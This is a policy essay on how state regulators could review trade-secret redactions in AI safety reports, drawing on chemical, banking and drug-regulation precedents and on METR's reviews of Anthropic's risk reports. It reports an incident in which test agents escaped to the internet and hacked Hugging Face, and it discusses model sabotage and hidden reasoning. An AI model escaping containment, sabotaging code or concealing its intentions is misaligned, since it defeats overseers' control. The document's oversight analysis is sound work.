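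Expiry is the check that takes officials the least work, because a claim ends without their reading the document if the company does nothing to renew it. But a company could lose a real secret because the employee who filed the claim has left. Chemical companies have complained about this kind of problem and about the work of tracking old claims, according to Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation*. EPA expects several thousand filings to come up for expiry by the end of 2027, and its officials said they were "scrambling" to get ready. A state that oversees a handful of AI developers could telephone each developer before a claim expires.

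A ten-year secrecy term is far too long for AI. Most of the secrets in Wexcombe's table lose their value within about a year, so a one-year term would suit them better. A company could renew it by showing that disclosure would still cause harm.

TSCA also presumes that confidentiality no longer applies once EPA bans or phases out a chemical, and the company has 30 days to argue otherwise. An AI law could apply the same presumption when a developer withdraws a model because it is dangerous. The developer might rebut it by showing that its next model uses the same technique.

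### Who can start a challenge

EPA can reopen secrecy claims it never selected for review. For example, it may ask a company to justify a claim again if it has made the chemical a high priority. It must ask if it has a reasonable basis to believe that the information doesn't qualify for protection, or if it determines that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk. An agency is well placed to reopen claims because it can read the hidden passage. But it has other work, and it may not know that a doctor or a water utility needs the passage.

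A member of the public can force a review by filing a freedom of information request for the material. EPA then has to decide whether the secrecy claim is valid, and the company has to justify it even if claims of that type are normally exempt from justification. This directs the agency's time toward information that somebody wants. But people can't see the withheld material, so they may request something useless or not know there is anything to request.

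Neither route works well for AI, because developers' reports to the states are exempt from records requests and developers keep the unredacted versions of what they publish. A legislature would have to create a separate right to petition for review. The petitioner should have to say what decision the redacted passage would help with, but shouldn't have to prove that the secrecy claim is false, which is impossible without reading the passage. A rival could abuse this right by challenging every redaction Wexcombe makes, so the regulator should be able to reject repetitive petitions quickly.

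Courts usually get involved when a company appeals the denial of a secrecy claim, but they can also expose a pattern of claims. EDF and other groups sued EPA in 2020, alleging among other things that it hides information from health and safety studies. Keller and Heckman's *CBI in the Crosshairs* (2026) reports that on December 24, 2025, the judge ordered EPA to give the groups unredacted notices for new chemicals. Steptoe puts the number of notices at about 84. The groups said the notices would prove their case, but a protective order limits what they can do with them.

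One of the companies, Arkema, sued in March 2026 to stop EPA from handing over its secrets, arguing that the order was too broad and the protections too weak. EPA missed the March 23 deadline, and the court later gave it until May 22, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Delays Release of Chemical Information from Arkema, Others* (2026).

Letting a critic read the redacted text under a court order is a good way to test whether an agency is enforcing the rules, but it is much too slow for routine checks of secrecy claims. The groups waited almost six years for the order, and an AI model would be long out of use by then.

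### Hattingh's four steps

Hattingh proposed a simpler procedure for AI safety plans, to go with the public-interest exception:

1. The developer sends its redactions and its reasons to the state attorney general.
2. The attorney general evaluates them against the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can respond and suggest another way to disclose what the public needs.
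4. The developer's updated plan is then released.

A legislature could make the second step optional or mandatory, set a higher or lower burden of proof, or assign the step to an independent body. The third step is the most valuable addition to the chemicals procedure. EPA negotiates over the generic names that stand in for secret chemicals, but for most other information it only approves or denies the secrecy claim. An AI developer can often disclose something nearly as useful in place of the secret.

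Optional review is a weak point because agencies may rarely use it. Before 2016, EPA could challenge secrecy claims but did so about 14 times a year. Hattingh also doubted that private auditors could make up for limited government review, because the developer chooses them and they may lack the interest or expertise to settle a disputed trade secret. That concern applies to Illinois, where auditors will start work in 2028. They might reasonably flag suspicious redactions, but the state should decide whether those redactions are justified.

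An attorney general's office would need technical help to check secrecy claims. Its lawyers can judge whether a company has kept something secret, but an engineer has to judge whether a rival could copy a method from a two-sentence description of it.

### How many people the job takes

Suppose a state oversees eight large developers. Each files 12 documents a year with 15 redactions per document, which makes 1,440 secrecy claims a year. A reviewer spends two hours on a typical claim, reading the passage and checking the developer's reasons. Developers contest one decision in ten, and each dispute takes another 40 hours.

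| | All claims | One-quarter sample |
|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed | 1,440 | 360 |
| First review, at 2 hours each | 2,880 hours | 720 hours |
| Disputes, at 40 hours each | 5,760 hours | 1,440 hours |
| Total | 8,640 hours | 2,160 hours |
| Full-time staff, at 1,700 hours a year | About 5 | About 1.3 |

Even the full review would need only a small office. If each employee costs $200,000 a year, a staff of five would cost $1 million, or $125,000 for each of eight developers, which is a tiny share of a large developer's revenue.

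The estimate depends mostly on disputes, which take up two-thirds of the time. If developers contested three decisions in ten, the full review would take 20,160 hours and about 12 people. Clear rules would therefore save more money than faster reviewers. A fixed list of facts that developers must publish would help by leaving less to argue about.

The state could charge developers for reviewing their secrecy claims. Under TSCA, EPA can set fees for requests to keep information confidential, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act*. Five employees would cost about $700 per redaction in this example. A fee that size would do little to discourage claims from a rich developer, but it would help pay for reviewers. Fees are an uncertain source of money if legislators have to keep renewing them. In 2026, Congress was considering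 whether to renew EPA's authority to collect fees, and *Proposed TSCA Amendments* warns that the programs will fall further short if it doesn't.

### What a sample misses

Reviewing a quarter of a company's documents works well for catching habitual overclaiming. If Wexcombe overclaims secrecy in all 12 of its documents, a reviewer who reads three of them will see it and can then check the other nine.

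Checking a random quarter of the 96 documents is a poor way to catch a single important redaction. If only one document hides a serious safeguard failure, the check will miss it three times out of four. If three documents do, there is still about a 42 percent chance of missing all of them. These odds would do little to deter a developer that wanted to hide one bad result.

EPA's method of taking every fourth filing would also be too predictable for AI. Nobody can easily guess which documents will be picked when more than a thousand companies are filing, but a developer might if only eight are. If a developer always files its documents in sets of four, the regulator could end up reading the same type of document every time. The regulator should draw the sample at random after the documents arrive.

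EPA also leaves amendments out of its sample of filings. A state should include them, because a developer might remove a commitment from its safety framework in an amendment and redact the explanation.

A better design would copy TSCA's split between chemical identities and everything else. The regulator would review every redaction that touches a test result, the conditions of a test or a known safeguard failure, and sample the rest. If a fifth of the 1,440 claims fell into the first group, it would review all 288 of those and 288 of the other 1,152. At an average of six hours each, including disputes, the reviews would take 3,456 hours, or about two full-time staff. Developers shouldn't decide which group a redaction belongs to, because some will label a safeguard failure as a business plan to make review less likely.

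### Reviewing a claim while the model is still in use

If EPA takes its full 90 days and then gives 30 days' notice, it can't publish anything for four months, even if the company doesn't sue. That delay matters less for a chemical, which may stay on the market for decades, than for an AI model that may be replaced within months. If Wexcombe replaced its chatbot after six months, customers could read the missing passage only during the last two, after most of them had already decided to rely on the model.

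Checking whether a report includes every fact on the fixed list takes about an hour, so a state could do it within five working days of publication and order the developer to add anything missing. The regulator could have 30 days to review redactions about risk, followed by the ten working days' notice suggested earlier, and EPA's 90-day limit could apply to the remaining claims.

The uncontested parts of a document should be published without waiting for secrecy claims to be justified and checked. Federal judge Loren AliKhan has ruled that EPA must publish the nonconfidential parts of a new-chemical notice within five days, The Hill reports. The state AI laws already require timely publication of transparency reports, which are due by deployment.

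Short deadlines require spare staff, because the work won't arrive evenly. EPA's open cases rose from 5,862 to 7,121 in three months of 2024, largely because of a reporting round that happens every four years. Developers may all review their frameworks at the same time of year, or release competing models in the same month. The state could stagger the yearly filings but not the releases. Five people who can handle 1,440 claims over a year will struggle if 500 arrive in March.

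The law must also specify what happens when the regulator is late in deciding a secrecy claim. Publishing the material automatically would punish the company for the state's delay and could destroy a real secret, while keeping it secret automatically, as under TSCA, rewards companies for making weak claims. A state could instead publish a list of overdue claims, with the age and general subject of each, and let anyone who has petitioned for the release of a passage ask a court to set a date for the decision.

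## Keeping unpublished reports safe inside government

A regulator that collects confidential information is responsible for protecting it. Bank regulators have done this since the nineteenth century. They see more of a company's private business than almost any other civilian agency and publish very little of it. Some of this information has leaked, and regulators have kept some of it secret while a bank was heading for collapse.

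### What bank examiners see

Federal law lets examiners investigate all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They usually do a full examination every 12 to 18 months, and at the largest banks they work year-round. They read loan files, board minutes and the bank's own estimates of how it could lose money. Then they grade the bank from 1 (the best) to 5 and list the problems it has to fix. The Federal Reserve calls these findings "matters requiring attention" or, if urgent, "matters requiring immediate attention."

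The grades and findings are confidential supervisory information. The Federal Reserve's regulation, in the eCFR, defines this as nonpublic information that the agency creates or obtains in supervising a bank, and anything derived from it. A bank can't tell investors its grade, even if it is good.

A rule proposed by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, would make explicit that a bank's own records are not supervisory information. In one of the rule's examples, a business plan on a bank's computers is not supervisory information, but the copy that the bank sends to its examiners is. An AI law needs the same distinction. Otherwise, a developer could send its test results to the state and then tell a worried customer that the law forbids it to discuss them.

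Davis Polk's *Are Banking Regulators Special* traces the secrecy of bank examinations to a time when bank panics were frequent and a rumor could start one. Examiners also think managers speak more frankly in private. Only the argument about frankness carries over well to AI. A run can destroy a sound bank in two days, because the bank has lent out the money its depositors want back. If customers abandon a chatbot, its developer loses revenue, but the model doesn't become more dangerous.

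Several legal rules support this frankness. Since 2006, banks have been able to give their regulators documents covered by attorney-client privilege without losing the privilege against anyone else. Otherwise, most courts would treat the privilege as lost once a bank showed the document to any outsider. Suppose Wexcombe's lawyers write a blunt memo about who ignored warnings before a safeguard failed. If sending it to the state would let everyone suing the company obtain it, Wexcombe will send a less candid account.

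The reporting section of New York's AI law has no such rule. The federal statute covers information that "any person" submits to a state bank supervisor, so a developer could argue that it protects reports to New York's AI office, which sits inside the state's banking regulator. That argument is weak, since Congress was thinking of banks, and it wouldn't help in California, where the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. A state can protect the memo in its own courts, but federal courts generally apply federal privilege law to federal claims, so full protection would take an act of Congress.

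An agency that receives another agency's supervisory information generally can't pass it on without permission. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without authority faces up to a year in prison and loses their job. A bank examiner who reveals the names of a bank's borrowers faces the same maximum sentence under a separate statute.

Regulators publish part of some documents and keep the rest confidential. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills," which explain how they could fail without bringing down the financial system. The public section describes the bank's main businesses, important subsidiaries and overall strategy. The confidential section contains the details, such as how much cash each subsidiary would need. Regulations list the topics that the public section must cover, so a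 bank can't reduce it to a paragraph. An AI developer's plan for shutting down a dangerous model could work the same way. The public would learn who can order a shutdown and how quickly it should happen, but only the regulator would learn which systems the staff would switch off.

### An insider and a hacked mailbox

In 2014 Goldman Sachs hired Rohit Bansal, a former bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Goldman advised banks, including one that Bansal had helped supervise. Jason Gross, a former colleague still at the New York Fed, passed Bansal confidential documents about that bank, and Bansal shared them with others at Goldman.

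Goldman paid $50 million to New York's Department of Financial Services in October 2015 and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve in August 2016. The Federal Reserve found that Goldman staff had also used confidential supervisory information in presentations to win business. Bansal and Gross each pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, theft of government property. In March 2016 a judge sentenced Bansal to two years' probation and a $5,000 fine, and Gross to one year's probation and a $2,000 fine.

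The fines on Goldman probably did more to deter other firms than the sentences, because a company that expects to pay $86 million for using a leaked document has reason to watch what its new hires bring with them. Federal law also bars a bank's senior examiners from working for that bank for a year after they leave government. That rule wouldn't have prevented the leak, since Bansal went to work for an adviser and the documents came from someone still in government.

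AI regulators and developers will recruit from the same small group of experts. An official who has read Wexcombe's test method can take it to a rival from memory. A one-year ban on joining any frontier developer or its advisers would reduce this risk but would also deter some of the people the regulator most needs to hire.

The OCC lost far more information to hackers, who spied on more than 100 email accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* reports that the breach involved more than 150,000 emails and began in June 2023, while S&P Global dates its start to May. On either date, the hackers had access for more than a year and a half before Microsoft alerted the agency to suspicious activity. The OCC (2025) confirmed the intrusion on February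 12, 2025 and notified Congress of a major incident on April 8. The emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition.

JPMorgan Chase and BNY then stopped sending information to the OCC electronically, and Banking Dive reports that Bank of America did too. Citi carried on as before, and a source told Banking Dive that the bank had never routinely emailed classified information to the agency.

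A state AI office could provoke the same reaction with a much smaller breach. If it held the test methods of all eight developers in the earlier staffing example, a thief could get them all in one break-in instead of eight. The developers spend heavily on security, and a new state office will struggle to match them. Criminal penalties for officials don't deter a foreign intelligence service.

### What the public didn't know about Silicon Valley Bank

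Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology startups in California, ended 2022 with 31 open supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Reuters reports that this was three times the average for a bank its size. In November 2021, examiners had issued six findings about how the bank managed the risk of running short of cash.

On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of bonds. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10. Chen, Heater and Vashishtha report in *Voluntary Disclosure in the Face of Bank Runs* that other small and regional banks lost $220 billion in deposits over the following two weeks.

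The Federal Reserve published its supervisory letters on Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank collapsed. *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* explains that the "substantial public interest" outweighed the need for confidentiality. Historians and legislators could still use the letters, but it was too late for them to help startups decide where to keep their payroll.

Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, recalls that virtually everyone, including the banking agencies, assigned considerable blame for the failure to supervision. Examiners had found serious problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. Secrecy was not the main cause, but because the findings were secret, outsiders could not see that deadlines were slipping and ask why.

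Supporters of disclosure think publication would have put pressure on both the bank and its examiners. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024) argues that public ratings would promote market discipline and let independent researchers judge how well supervision works. In *US bank supervision needs more speed, transparency in wake of SVB debacle*, Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution compares a secret rating to a restaurant's failed health inspection that diners never hear about. Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information* adds that secrecy prevents well-run banks from proving that they are well run.

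The case against publication is that it could have caused the same run sooner. The OCC warns that poorly controlled disclosure can drive away customers and lead to bank runs, and that examiners would soften their criticism if they feared these outcomes. Liberty Street Economics (2023), the New York Fed's research blog, describes most of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors as financially naive compared with the firms that hold most uninsured deposits. Such depositors might not be able to tell a fixable weakness from a fatal one.

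It is hard to know which side is right about this bank. Its published accounts showed about $15 billion in unrealized losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its equity, and most depositors did nothing for months. A published downgrade in 2022 might have prompted the bank to raise money while it still could, or it might have led depositors to empty the bank in a weekend.

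Publishing only totals avoids the danger of a bank run but doesn't tell depositors whether their own bank has problems. *If Only We Knew the Problems Facing America's Banks* (Advisor Perspectives, 2024) reports that 18 large banks had 221 findings outstanding in June 2023, up from 157 a year earlier, and that about half of the banks lacked a satisfactory rating.

An AI regulator can be more open than a bank regulator, because its disclosures can't start a bank run. If Wexcombe misses the deadline to fix a serious safeguard failure, the regulator could publish that the fix is overdue, and by how long, without describing a flaw that attackers could exploit. The regulator could also be required to report the details to an outside official, such as the state's inspector general, who would ask why nobody had enforced the deadline.

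### Changes to bank secrecy since 2025

Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, says in *Modernizing supervision and regulation* that the agency published its supervisory operating principles for the first time in October 2025. In January 2026, Bowman announced that the agency was also reviewing its secrecy rules, partly so that banks could coordinate better against fraud (ABA Banking Journal, *Bowman*, 2026).

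The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, and the OCC then proposed new rules. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026) explains that a bank could share supervisory information with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without first asking the regulator. Most outside recipients would sign a confidentiality agreement that the regulator itself could enforce in court. Comments on both proposals closed on October 5, 2026.

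The OCC also wants to delete a reference to criminal penalties from its regulations. Regulators have long treated unauthorized disclosure as theft of government property, which Open Banker calls bad law and bad policy. The OCC says the threat of these penalties makes banks afraid to share information even when they have a good reason and could get permission.

These changes would mainly help banks and their business partners. The public would gain most from both agencies' proposals to make records easier to release after 25 years. If the Federal Reserve had such a rule, the 2022 findings about Silicon Valley Bank would become available in 2047.

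An AI law can avoid the problem the OCC describes by listing the people a developer may tell about a regulator's findings. Wexcombe should be free to warn its cloud provider, its insurer and other developers about a weakness without the state's permission.

### Secrets that a supplier sends directly

Suppliers' secrets complicate reporting for AI developers, and drug regulators have a way to handle the same problem. A company that makes an ingredient or a container can describe its manufacturing process in a drug master file and send it directly to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The supplier then gives the drug company a letter that authorizes FDA to consult the file. The drug company includes a copy of the letter in its application and never has to see the confidential part of the file.

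FDA reviews a master file only when someone's application relies on it, and it doesn't approve or reject the file itself. If it finds a problem, it sends the details to the supplier and tells the drug company only that the file is deficient. A supplier that changes the file must notify the customers that rely on it so they can update their applications.

This arrangement depends on FDA spotting hazards that the customer can't look for. In 2018 companies recalled versions of the blood pressure drug valsartan because they contained a probable carcinogen. The impurity had formed after a Chinese supplier changed its manufacturing process. FDA later acknowledged that neither regulators nor the industry had fully understood how the impurity could form.

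A similar file could work for companies that supply AI developers. Suppose a publisher licenses scientific papers to Wexcombe for training but won't tell Wexcombe exactly how it selected and cleaned them. The publisher could explain this in a file it sends to the regulator, and Wexcombe's safety report would cite the file by number. A cloud provider could likewise describe to the regulator how it guards model weights, without telling Wexcombe how it protects a competitor's.

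The file should never be the only record of a hazard. If the collection includes detailed work on pathogens, Wexcombe needs to be told, because otherwise it may not test for what the model has learned. The state laws require reports from developers, so a legislature would have to create this route for suppliers and assign someone to read what they send.

### When someone requests the records

A newspaper can ask to see almost anything a government agency holds. In 2011 the *Argus Leader* of South Dakota asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamps. The request led to *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, which the Supreme Court decided on June 24, 2019. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts "confidential" commercial information, and since 1974 courts had generally applied this exemption only when there was evidence that release would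 cause substantial competitive harm.

The Court dropped that requirement. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential. Three justices would still have required genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests. They objected that a company's habit of keeping something secret should not be enough to exempt it from a law meant to open government files.

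Under this test, a federal agency could withhold nearly everything an AI developer sent it in confidence, since developers keep almost everything private. The main remaining check is a 2016 amendment that lets an agency withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest the exemption protects. Courts have disagreed about what counts as harm to a company's interest.

The decision doesn't bind states, which have their own public-records laws. New York's general exemption still requires "substantial injury to the competitive position" of the company, as quoted in PEER's *New York Public Record Laws*. But the state's AI law exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments without applying this test, whether or not they contain a secret (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026).

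A blanket exemption has the advantage that a developer knows before filing that a court won't release its report. But it gives a merely embarrassing report the same protection as instructions for defeating a safeguard. The exemption could instead end once the developer has fixed the problem, after which the state's ordinary test would apply.

### New York's office and sharing between states

New York's reports will go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), inside the Department of Financial Services. The department has handled secret examination reports for years and collected $50 million from Goldman. DIGIT is just starting. Spangler (2026) reported its first full-time hire in September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office opened its online portal for developers on November 10, according to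 Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

The law requires the office to take "all reasonable precautions" to restrict internal-use reports to authorized staff. It does not explicitly require the same for incident reports, which may describe a flaw that attackers can still use. The section also sets no deadline for telling a developer that someone has stolen its report. The office can fix both gaps through its own procedures without waiting for the legislature.

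DIGIT may pass reports to other government bodies and may consider the risk to trade secrets and security when doing so. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing financial-regulatory platform to share reports securely between states. Narayan begins with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents with some safeguards turned off. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet and worked together to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model.

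Using a platform that regulators already trust would be quicker and cheaper than building one for a handful of developers. It would also mean New York didn't have to email reports to other states, the kind of practice that left so much information in the OCC's mailboxes.

Even when states share a report through a secure platform, its protection can depend on the law of the state that receives it. New York's statute keeps a shared report exempt from New York's public-records law, but it can't exempt the report from another state's. If an agency in a state with no similar exemption downloads the report, a journalist there could request it. Federal law protects information shared through one such platform, the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, with officials who oversee mortgages or financial services. The agencies that receive AI reports in California and Illinois handle emergencies,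 so they might not qualify. New York could let other states read a report on screen without downloading it, and could first ask each of them for a written opinion on whether its own law would protect the report.

### The June 2026 federal order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let federal officials examine AI models with advanced hacking abilities. Participating developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified testing process to decide which models qualify. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives August 1 as the deadline for designing the tests and the voluntary framework.

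The order makes access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual property protection" and to limits on use and disclosure. The Goldman case shows why insider risk belongs on that list. But the order leaves the agencies to decide what is appropriate, and Ropes & Gray advised developers to examine the detailed terms before opting in. A developer would want to know where the model will run, who can copy it and when officials must delete it.

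A developer would also want to know what the government finds. Wilson Sonsini points out that agencies will share assessment results only "as appropriate," so a developer could hand over its model and learn little about how the model performed. Ropes & Gray warns that someone could subpoena information that companies share through the order's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

An executive order can't add an exemption to the Freedom of Information Act, so after *Argus Leader*, a developer should get a written promise of confidentiality before giving the government anything.

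The order disclaims any power to require a license, and a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part. This gives the agencies a reason to offer good security. But developers must file the reports that state law requires, so the states need to write their security promises into binding rules.

### Safeguards for a state AI office

Bank regulators tightened their procedures on July 16, 2026, more than a year after the OCC told Congress about its breach. Their experience suggests the following rules for an AI office:

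1. Don't collect a document if an examiner can read it at the developer's office or on the developer's system. The examiner should record a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, and the developer should have to preserve the original.
2. Keep what the office does collect out of email. Store each developer's files separately, so that one stolen password doesn't expose all of them.
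3. Give access to named people who need a particular file, and log every time they open it. Someone outside the team should check the logs.
4. Set a deletion date when a file arrives, and extend it only for an open investigation or a legal duty to keep records.
5. Tell a developer about a breach within 72 hours, as the federal bank regulators have promised to do for banks.
6. Hold contractors and other agencies to the same rules before they receive anything.
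7. Punish deliberate leaks, including by fining any company that knowingly uses the material. Protect officials who report a danger to an inspector general or a legislator.
8. Send overdue safety findings to someone outside the office automatically, so that confidentiality doesn't hide the regulator's own delay.

If examiners read documents on site and leave them with the developer, they can't compare this year's test with last year's, and an investigator may later need a record that the company would rather not keep. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) addresses this by letting banks nominate documents as highly sensitive while examiners decide how to handle them. Examples include detailed results of penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the bank's systems. Examiners may read such a document on the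 bank's system or accept a redacted version, but they can still obtain the document if they need it for their records.

Banks would like to go further. SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), from a securities industry association, recommends that regulators view most sensitive material on systems the firm controls, and that firms not share their most sensitive security data, including penetration test results, externally at all. Those results would show an attacker where to break in, so the risk is real. But for an AI regulator, the equivalent document is the record of experts trying to defeat a model's safeguards, which is often the best evidence of whether those safeguards work. An examiner should therefore be able to read the record itself rather than rely on the developer's description of it, though the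 developer can reasonably insist that the examiner read it in a locked room with no phone.

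## Giving outside reviewers access to the full record

A new state office that can read a developer's full record may not employ anyone who can tell a good test of an AI model from a bad one. Many people outside government could judge the test, but they see only the redacted version. An outside reviewer with secure access to the full record can explain it to the regulator and tell the public whether the redacted version represents it fairly.

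Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what such a reader can catch. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The evaluation organization METR also read the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, as Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two." Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, and only someone with both versions could have noticed that it was less informative than the private estimate allowed. The clearer wording would have given rivals hardly any more information.

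### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outsider to read the full record. Section 10(d) of the Act requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

The auditor must be competent, which includes having experience "employing or contracting with" people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by hiring a few specialists for the job. This makes it easier to find enough auditors, but the specialists may see only what the firm thinks to show them.

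Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but can't make payment or the amount depend on the findings. The developer still chooses the auditor, and nothing in the section stops it from hiring a more lenient one the next year.

The developer must provide all materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement, and accept limits on taking notes and on copying, keeping or removing documents. A total ban on notes would conflict with the requirement that the audit follow generally accepted auditing standards, which ordinarily call for enough written evidence for another experienced auditor to follow the work. An auditor who reads hundreds of pages of test logs without notes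 also can't reliably compare Monday's figures with Thursday's. The developer could instead let the auditor keep notes in a locked cabinet at its office.

The auditor then writes a report covering:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommended improvements;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the rules;
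- who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they had, and how the auditor managed them;
- the audit's methods and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed.

The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results. The last item on the list could be especially useful because it might show that the auditor read summaries of the tests but never saw the logs.

This is an audit of compliance, so a developer can pass it with a weak safety plan. If Wexcombe promises in its framework to run a weapons test of only 20 questions, and does so, the auditor can report that it complied without saying whether 20 questions are enough.

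Summaries of the law differ about what the audit covers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, but the statute limits it to "this Section," meaning section 10, which covers the framework, the transparency reports and the summaries of internal-use risk. The duty to report incidents is in section 15, so an auditor may not have to check whether Wexcombe reported one. Section 17 gives some support for a broader reading. It lets companies follow a federal law instead of the Illinois one only if the federal law requires comparable audits, and it mentions audits of incident reporting.

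Section 10 also contains the limits on redaction, so an auditor who finds that Wexcombe blacked out a passage without a lawful reason should report the redaction as a deviation if it is material.

### The state's copy has redactions too

The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the same copy to the state's emergency agency and the attorney general, as Latham & Watkins notes. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the statute lets the developer redact what they see, too.

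However, the Act's public-records exemption covers any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" either office. The drafters apparently expected officials to hold some unredacted reports, but the audit rule gives them no way to demand one. The attorney general could seek the full report in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

As a result, a private auditor may know more about a developer's compliance than the state does, and the Act doesn't require the auditor to tell the state anything directly. The developer can also redact the auditor's report, even though the report may criticize its redactions. Suppose the auditor writes that Wexcombe improperly redacted the conditions of its weapons test, and describes those conditions to explain why. Wexcombe could black out the whole paragraph as a trade secret. The auditor can make this harder by putting the finding in its own sentence,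 such as "The redaction on page 14 does not protect a trade secret," and the evidence in an appendix.

A better solution would be to amend the Act so that officials can read the full report. They could do so on the developer's system without taking a copy, and the existing exemption would cover any copy they did take.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

The Illinois audits are more than a year away, so the best evidence on how reviewers perform comes from voluntary work. In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR a draft report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as hiding a flaw in the code for a future model.

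According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted reports, an internal team's draft critique, sample data from earlier tests, and written answers to a checklist of assumptions. METR could publish the checklist but not the answers.

Anthropic asked METR to assess what its redactions covered, whether the stated reasons for them were right, whether they reasonably balanced confidentiality against the public's interest in transparency, and whether they mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. METR found that the redactions covered technical details, such as how the company filters training data, and thought they were justified on balance. But METR's conclusion relied partly on redacted evidence about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, and it recommended that Anthropic summarize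 this evidence for readers. The final report disclosed that METR had seen an estimate of the increase in computing power behind the model, but did not give the figure.

METR's questions also led to a correction. Anthropic had answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure may teach a model to leave its real intentions out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

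METR couldn't check other claims as thoroughly. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it finished the review. It also couldn't directly verify the estimates of computing power.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and judged five redactions by the same criteria. Anthropic had labeled four of them "intellectual property protection." METR noted that one of these was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR also thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. None of the redacted text greatly influenced METR's conclusions.

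METR published some facts that Anthropic's report had left out. For example, Anthropic had scanned the model's training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power, and the scan had failed on 4 percent of them. METR added that a basic manual check of those tasks had found nothing especially worrying. But METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published each of the other items it had shared privately. A reviewer who looks only at the redactions can miss important facts that the company never put in the document.

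This was a bigger problem with Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk that its models could automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report contained no specific redactions for METR to judge. Yet METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no," and concluded that the evidence in the report did not adequately support the report's claim of very low risk. METR still agreed with the claim, based on evidence from elsewhere. It published both its original review and an updated one so readers could see what changed after Anthropic responded.

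In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret.

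In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't check most of the evidence, so they have to decide how far to trust METR. They at least know that an informed outsider disagrees with Anthropic about the threshold.

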